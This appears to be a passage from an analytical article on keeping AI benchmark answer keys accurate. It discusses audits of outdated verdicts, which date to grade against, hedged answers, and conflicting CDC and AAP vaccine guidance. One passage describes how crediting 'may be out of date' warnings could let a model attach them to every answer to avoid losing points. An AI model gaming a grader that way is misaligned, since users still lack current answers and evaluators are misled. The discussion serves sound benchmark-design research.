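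Most of the corrections concern verdicts that were wrong from the start. A case closer to an out-of-date key appeared when Huang and colleagues tried their program, DeepFact-Eval, on SciFact, an older benchmark. SciFact includes the claim that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports the claim, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, so DeepFact-Eval rejected it. The newer finding covers a wider range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so an auditor would have to decide whether it contradicts the claim or only adds to it.

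### When the models under test influence the key

DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the second and third audits, and it later came first on the benchmark it had helped to revise. It scored 83.4 percent using GPT-4.1, compared with 69.1 percent for the best rival. It also did at least as well as its rivals on the hidden claims, whose answers it couldn't influence, so its lead is probably real, though the size of the lead is less certain.

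A challenger can gain an unfair advantage even if the auditor never makes a mistake. Suppose two equally good programs, X and Y, each disagree with the key on 100 of 600 claims. Each is right on 40 of its 100, and their disagreements don't overlap. Both start with a score of 500. If only X may challenge the key, the auditor accepts its 40 correct challenges. X rises to 540, and Y falls to 460 because it had agreed with those 40 wrong verdicts. If Y may then challenge too, both return to 500, which is the number of claims each got right.

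The maintenance rules make this one-sided situation likely. To save money, Huang and colleagues plan to start an audit only when a new program beats the current key on the hidden claims. A weaker program may still be right about some verdicts that the key has wrong, but its disagreements will never be audited. Auditing a random sample of every program's disagreements would reduce the problem. In the researchers' simulation, checking half of the disagreements in each round still brought accuracy to 85.3 percent after three rounds, which suggests that partial audits work fairly well.

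They recognize that repeated updates could adapt the key to the reasoning or search habits of the programs involved. Their main safeguard is a new expert review once more than 5 percent of the verdicts, about 47 claims, have changed. They also require reports to name the key version and recommend either comparing models on a frozen version or regrading stored replies with a single version.

Outside checks will be needed more in future, because the plan is for programs to do most of the auditing. The hidden claims can be used to test whether those programs still catch planted errors. They are less useful for finding verdicts that new research has overturned, because their answers were chosen to be easy to confirm and mostly depend on errors the researchers added themselves.

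## Which date, and whose guidance, should a model be judged by?

Even when an answer key has a complete dated record for every question, the grader still has to choose which entry to use. The grader could go by the day of the test, the date in the question or the model's training cutoff. The grader faces a similar choice when two expert bodies give different advice on the same day.

### Three possible dates

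The best argument for grading against the answers that are correct on the day of the test is that people mostly ask questions to act on the answers. A parent who asks which vaccines a child needs is looking for the current schedule, even if it changed after the model's developers stopped collecting data. FreshQA grades by current answers, and RT-QA goes furthest by looking up each answer when the model replies.

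When a question includes a date, grading by that date matches what the user asked. Someone who asks who led Britain in 1995 doesn't want today's prime minister. Grading this way also makes the score repeatable, no matter when the test is run. SimpleQA's dated questions follow this rule, as do the TempoMed-Bench questions that name a guideline's year.

The argument for judging a model by its training cutoff is that it's fairer. A model without web search can't have learned about later events. If two developers use equally good methods and one trains its model six months later, the newer model will score higher on current facts only because its training data is more recent. Grading each model on the facts as of its own cutoff would measure how well it learned the text it was given.

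Few benchmarks seem to grade this way. The closest example in *ViAdminShift*'s comparison of similar resources is evolveQA, a set of 922 questions based on updates from two cloud-computing services and the World Health Organization. As a hint, it gives the model a present date earlier than the model's training cutoff, so the model only has to answer for a period its training data covers.

The cutoff rule is hard to apply because developers don't always publish the cutoff date. Hu and colleagues list no date for 5 of their 13 models. Training data can also describe some events before they happen. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted the provincial reform on 12 June 2025, almost three weeks before it took effect. The training data for a model with a cutoff between those dates could have included reports that the number of provinces was about to fall, but the rule would still require the old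 number.

Web search weakens the fairness argument much more, because a model can use it to look up recent facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025, and 54 of the 64 SealQA questions in Hu and colleagues' study refer to 2025 or 2026. The model answered 10 of the 64 correctly without search and 36 with it. Only 10 questions refer to earlier years, so at least 26 of the 36 correct answers were about 2025 or 2026.

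### One answer under three rules

Suppose a model with a training cutoff of December 2024 takes a test in April 2026 and gives 146 as the number of known moons of Saturn. The published count was 146 from 2023, 274 from March 2025 and 285 about a year later. The table shows how this answer would be graded on three versions of the question, with the required answer in brackets.

| Question | Day of the test | Date in the question | Training cutoff |
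|---|---|---|---|
| How many known moons does Saturn have? | Wrong (285) | No date given | Right (146) |
| How many had astronomers recognized by the end of 2025? | Wrong (285) | Wrong (274) | Right (146) |
| How many had astronomers recognized by the end of 2023? | Wrong (285) | Right (146) | Right (146) |

Grading by the day of the test marks a correct answer wrong in the last row, and grading by the cutoff accepts an answer to a different question from the one asked in the second row. A date in the question should therefore take priority over both the test date and the cutoff.

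An undated question is better judged by the facts on the day of the test, because "does Saturn have" refers to the present. When a model answers from memory, a second score based on the facts as of its training cutoff is also useful. A model that does badly on current facts but well on facts as of its cutoff is only out of date, while one that does badly on both didn't learn the facts well.

### Does "as of my last information" deserve credit?

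The model might instead reply, "As of my last information, Saturn has 146 known moons." That sentence is true, but it would get no credit under FreshQA's Strict rule because the count can change.

Under the SealQA grading instructions that Hu and colleagues used, a hedged answer is accepted if it contains the right information and rejected if it contains a false statement. In their example of a rejected reply, the model guesses that Barack Obama has a child named James and advises the user to check for updates. That was never true, but the instructions don't distinguish it from an answer that was right until last month. A reply of "I don't know" is graded "not attempted", which also earns nothing.

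A warning that an answer may be out of date is useful because it prompts the user to check. If an outdated answer scores the same with or without the warning, developers have no reason to keep the warning. But if outdated answers with a warning get full credit, a model could add one to every answer and never lose a point for outdated knowledge, while the user would still not have the current answer. And if the model has a search tool, the warning mostly shows that the model didn't use it.

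A reasonable compromise is to give outdated answers no credit for accuracy but separately count how often the model warns that an answer may be out of date. Suppose two models each give 30 outdated answers. One warns the user on 27 of them and on only 5 of 100 questions whose answers can never change. The other warns on every question in both groups. Only the first model's warnings help users identify which answers may be outdated, yet the second would score higher if the benchmark counted warnings on outdated answers alone.

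An answer is also easier to grade if the model names a date. A grader can confirm from the dated record that "as of December 2024, 146" was right at the time, but can check "as of my last information" only if the developer has published the model's cutoff date.

### How much difference a stated date makes

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, examined whether models that name a former office-holder have also learned who the new one is. *ViAdminShift* cites this study for its date-prefix result. The researchers took 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, including heads of state, company bosses and sports coaches. They tested four small base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

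For each change, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave the old and new names as answers to questions such as "Who is the chief executive of this company?" Each of the four models gave the old name the higher probability in 53 to 54 percent of cases. The researchers then asked again with a date from the newer person's time in office. Among the changes where a model gave the new name a reasonable probability, adding the date made the new name the more probable answer in 4 to 10 percent of cases.

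On those cases, a short prefix such as "In 2021:" restored the newer name 61 to 81 percent of the time. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact worked only 15 to 42 percent of the time. A maintainer who wants current answers should probably state the date instead of asking for the "current" fact.

The 61 to 81 percent covers only cases the researchers selected because a differently worded date had already changed the model's preference. It therefore mainly shows that a second wording often works where the first did, and the selection also favors the date over the instruction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prefix restored the newer name in about 480 cases, or 5.5 percent of all the changes in the benchmark. The prefix also changed the preferred name in 2 to 7 percent of control cases, depending on the model.

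When the base models wrote freely, no prompt consistently produced the newer name. *ViAdminShift* found that including a date in the question helps, and this finding is more relevant to everyday use because it comes from chat models' written answers.

The date in a prompt can affect answers that have nothing to do with time. *ViAdminShift* cites a 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that some models and providers automatically insert today's date into the system prompt. Changing only that date moved scores on time-independent benchmarks by up to 14 points. Researchers should record every date the model receives, including any they didn't add themselves.

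### When a year is too vague

Hu and colleagues gave their search-using models a year for every FreshQA and SealQA question. They told the models to interpret words such as "current" and "latest" as referring to that year, and to use the end of the year if they needed a precise point. This makes the intended date much clearer than "latest" alone, but it can make a good reference answer wrong. If someone wrote a question in spring 2025 and the answer changed that autumn, the stored answer would be out of date by the end of the year, even though it was correct when written. This may explain some of the outdated answers the researchers found.

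For 21 SealQA questions, the year was 2026, which hadn't ended when the models were tested. Taken literally, the prompt required the models to predict the state of the world in December. They presumably gave the latest facts they could find, and the answer key was presumably written the same way. A full date, such as 1 September 2026, would avoid both problems.

The researchers didn't run the same questions without a year, so their results don't show how much the instruction helped. They did test the effect of document dates by swapping the timestamps of outdated and correct pages. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points, although the text stayed the same. Swapping the source domains of adversarial and correct pages lowered accuracy more, by 23.6 points. The models seem to rely heavily on a page's publisher as well as its date.

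### One benchmark, many authorities

Medical benchmarks also have to choose whose advice counts. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPGBench, which draws on 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international bodies. Language models extracted 32,155 recommendations from these guidelines and wrote a conversation between a patient and a clinician for each.

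To test whether a model follows the guidance, the researchers cut off the conversation just before the clinician gives the recommended advice. The model under test writes the next reply, and GPT-4o judges whether it contains the recommendation. GPT-5 scored highest of the eight models, at 63.2 percent, and Llama 3 8B scored lowest, at 21.8 percent.

Each reply is graded against one recommendation from one guideline. The conversations were meant to fit the guideline's country, but Tan and colleagues didn't tell the models which guideline applied. A reply that follows another country's equally respectable advice can therefore fail. The researchers didn't count how often their guidelines conflict, so it is unclear how much this lowers the scores. Some guidelines may also be out of date, since the oldest date from 2015 and the researchers excluded superseded ones only if the source had marked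 them as archived.

Naming the guideline in the question would make the grading fairer, but models often can't identify which guideline a recommendation comes from. In a separate test, models received the full conversation and had to identify the recommendation and the title of its guideline. GPT-5 identified 79.5 percent of the recommendations but only 29.7 percent of the titles, and no other model identified more than 13.2 percent of the titles.

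The choice of authority may also favor some developers. GPT-5 was better than DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models at naming guidelines from most regions, but worse at naming those from mainland China, where the other three models were developed. Tan and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may have trained their models more thoroughly on Chinese guidelines.

### The American vaccine schedule

Authorities within one country can also disagree. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) had published a joint childhood vaccine schedule since 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous vaccine schedule despite CDC’s changes* (2026). In January 2026 the CDC cut the diseases for which it recommends routine vaccination from 17 to 11. Later that month the AAP published its own schedule, which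 covers 18.

The health department, which oversees the CDC, said a review of 20 peer nations had found the United States to be an "outlier" in how many vaccines it recommended, as WSFL-TV's *Pediatricians group issues vaccine schedule at odds with CDC* reported. Doctors quoted in HealthDay's *Doctors Turn to Pediatric Group's Vaccine Schedule After CDC Changes* (2026) replied that no new research showed the vaccines to be unsafe or unnecessary. By 20 January, guidelines in 28 states differed from the federal schedule, so official advice depended on where a child lived.

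A federal judge then blocked the CDC's reductions on 16 March, and the government didn't appeal that part of the order, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The hearing on 6 October concerned only the membership of the CDC's vaccine panel. WTOP News' *Childhood and Teen Vaccinations* (2026) reported in July that the CDC was technically still using its 2025 schedule.

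The table shows how these events affect the question "Should every healthy child routinely receive a flu vaccine?"

| Period | CDC | AAP |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 January to 16 March 2026 | No, decide with a doctor | Yes |
| Since the court order | Yes | Yes |

A key based on the CDC's advice would have gone out of date in January and become correct again ten weeks later. A judge made the second change, so a maintainer who waited for the CDC to publish a new schedule would have missed it.

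CPGBench contains a closely related recommendation from the CDC's own panel, that everyone aged six months or older should get a flu vaccine every year unless they have a medical reason not to. During those ten weeks, a model that accurately described the CDC's new position on healthy children could have failed this item.

### Choosing between the authorities

When the AAP and the CDC disagree, a benchmark could base its key on one named body, accept both answers, or drop the question. To compare these policies, suppose a benchmark asks, for each of the 18 diseases on the AAP's schedule, whether every healthy child should be routinely vaccinated against it. One model follows the AAP's schedule and another follows the CDC's January schedule. The two schedules agree on 11 diseases and disagree on 7.

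| Policy in February 2026 | Model that follows the AAP | Model that follows the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| AAP key | 18 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| CDC key | 11 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Accept both | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Drop disputed questions | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

After the court order, the CDC key would again list 17 of the 18 vaccines as routinely recommended, apparently all except the COVID-19 vaccine. The two models' scores under that key would become 17 and 12, although neither model had changed.

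Grading by one body's advice gives clear grades only if the question names that body. Otherwise a model loses points for following another authority that many doctors trust. Adding a date keeps the answer from changing, as with Saturn's moons, but the question then tests whether the model knows what the AAP said, not whether the advice is good.

Accepting both answers works badly for yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses on the seven disputed diseases also gets full marks. It works better when there are more possible answers. The AAP recommends two doses of the HPV vaccine, while the CDC's January schedule recommended one, so a grader could accept either and still reject "three". A stricter version would require the model to say which body recommends what, which would also be more useful to a parent.

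Dropping disputed questions avoids taking sides, but it removes the ones on which people may most need help. Someone must also decide which bodies' guidance counts, or any small group could get a question dropped by disagreeing with everyone else. If a maintainer drops a question, it is better to suspend it and record why than to delete it permanently, because the dispute may be short. The one over the flu question lasted only ten weeks.

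The best default is to name the body and the date in the question. If a question names no body and respected authorities differ, the grader should require the answer to give both positions. It makes sense to suspend a question when nobody can establish what the current advice is, for example while a court order is unclear.

### When a model is ahead of the guidance

Any answer key based on expert consensus will sometimes penalize a model for giving a correct answer before experts accept it. A model that answered in 2011 that long-term antibiotics help prevent urinary infections in children would have lost a point until Cochrane's reviewers reached the same conclusion in 2019. If developers train models to score well on such keys, the models may become less likely to revise their answers when the evidence changes.

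The usual reply is that a grader can't tell foresight from error. HPV vaccination is an example. Several recent studies found that one dose protects as well as two, according to the Los Angeles Times, but no HPV vaccine is licensed for single-dose use in the United States. A model's answer of "one dose" may come from evaluating those studies, repeating the CDC's January schedule or guessing. A grader using the AAP's answer of two doses can't tell which.

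Tan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes gave advice that matched guidelines published after its release in May 2024, and they examined 20 such cases by hand. Some of the advice was already in an earlier edition of the guidelines. Other matches came from general good manners, such as encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help. The judge was also too generous in some cases, such as when it gave GPT-4o credit for recommending the drug tebentafusp although the model had only mentioned "immunotherapy".

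One explanation partly supports the objection. A 2025 guideline tells pregnant women who have had weight-loss surgery to ask their surgical unit for advice on folic acid and other nutrients. Similar advice may already have appeared in a 2019 consensus paper, and the model could have learned it from there. It would then have been ahead of the guideline, but not of other experts. The researchers don't say how many of the 20 cases had each explanation. They also looked only at matches, so they didn't check how often GPT-4o had disagreed with the guidance of its time and turned out to be wrong.

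The objection is much weaker if the question asks what a particular body recommends. A well-informed model can then say that the AAP recommends two doses, add that recent studies suggest one may be enough, and still be marked correct. The objection still applies to questions such as "How many doses does a child need?", where the answer key is based on the body's advice as if it were fact.

The reply is also weaker when the grader can read the model's reasons. An auditor like the one in DeepFact could check the HPV studies and decide whether they justify a different answer. The auditor would have to verify every source, though, because the models in CPGBench rarely named the right guideline.

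Researchers could measure foresight by saving a model's replies and waiting for the guidance to change. Suppose a model disagrees with the key on 100 of 1,000 questions, and over the next five years the guidance changes on 150 of the 1,000. If the model's disagreements had nothing to do with later changes, about 15 of them would fall on those 150 questions, and fewer would match the new answers. If 40 matched, the model would have shown foresight, and researchers could credit those answers afterwards. But the other 60 would still have no support, so crediting all 100 at the time would have rewarded more unsupported answers than good predictions.
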